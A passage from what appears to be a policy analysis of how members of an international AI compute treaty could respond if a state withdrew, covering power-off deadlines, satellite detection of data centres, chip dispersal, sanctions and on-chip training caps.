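| 24 hours | 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for powering off, and an emergency Council meeting |
| 3 days | 10^25 FLOP | Wider sanctions if the site is still running |
| 30 days | 10^26 FLOP | Measures against a state that may have a frontier model |

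The members should demand that the site power off, because they could not check a promise not to train. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. This site is ten times larger, and its location is known. Its heat would show whether it was running, but not whether the chips were training a model or serving customers. A government with nothing to hide could switch off the chips within hours, let the inspectors back in and continue its withdrawal. Refusing would be fairly strong evidence of a prohibited run, though a government might also refuse out of pride or to keep essential services running.

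The state might instead move the chips. By weight, 12,500 servers would fill about 80 lorries. Spread over a dozen buildings, they would form clusters of around 8,000 chips. Satellites could not reliably find clusters that small, but each could exceed the limit in under four days. Other members therefore need to watch the site from the first hour. They could use the technical body's register to work out exactly how many chips were missing, which they could not do for a state that had never joined.

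If the state ignored the deadline, the other members could suspend their own obligations, but this would start a race. They would do better to keep the cap among themselves and put more pressure on the state. They could also offer to discuss its original complaint, as the United States did with North Korea in 1993. An attack on the data centre would have to meet the legal conditions for force, and it might come too late if someone had already copied the model's weights.

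If the departing state were the United States or China, the response would be much weaker, because the Council could not agree on one and sanctions would hurt both sides. The remaining power would probably expel the other's inspectors and prepare to train its own models, so the agreement might collapse within days. The most useful safeguards would be those built into the chips before day 1, such as slow connections between groups of chips or a training cap in the secure processor. A determined government could eventually remove them, but the other side would have more than seven hours to respond.
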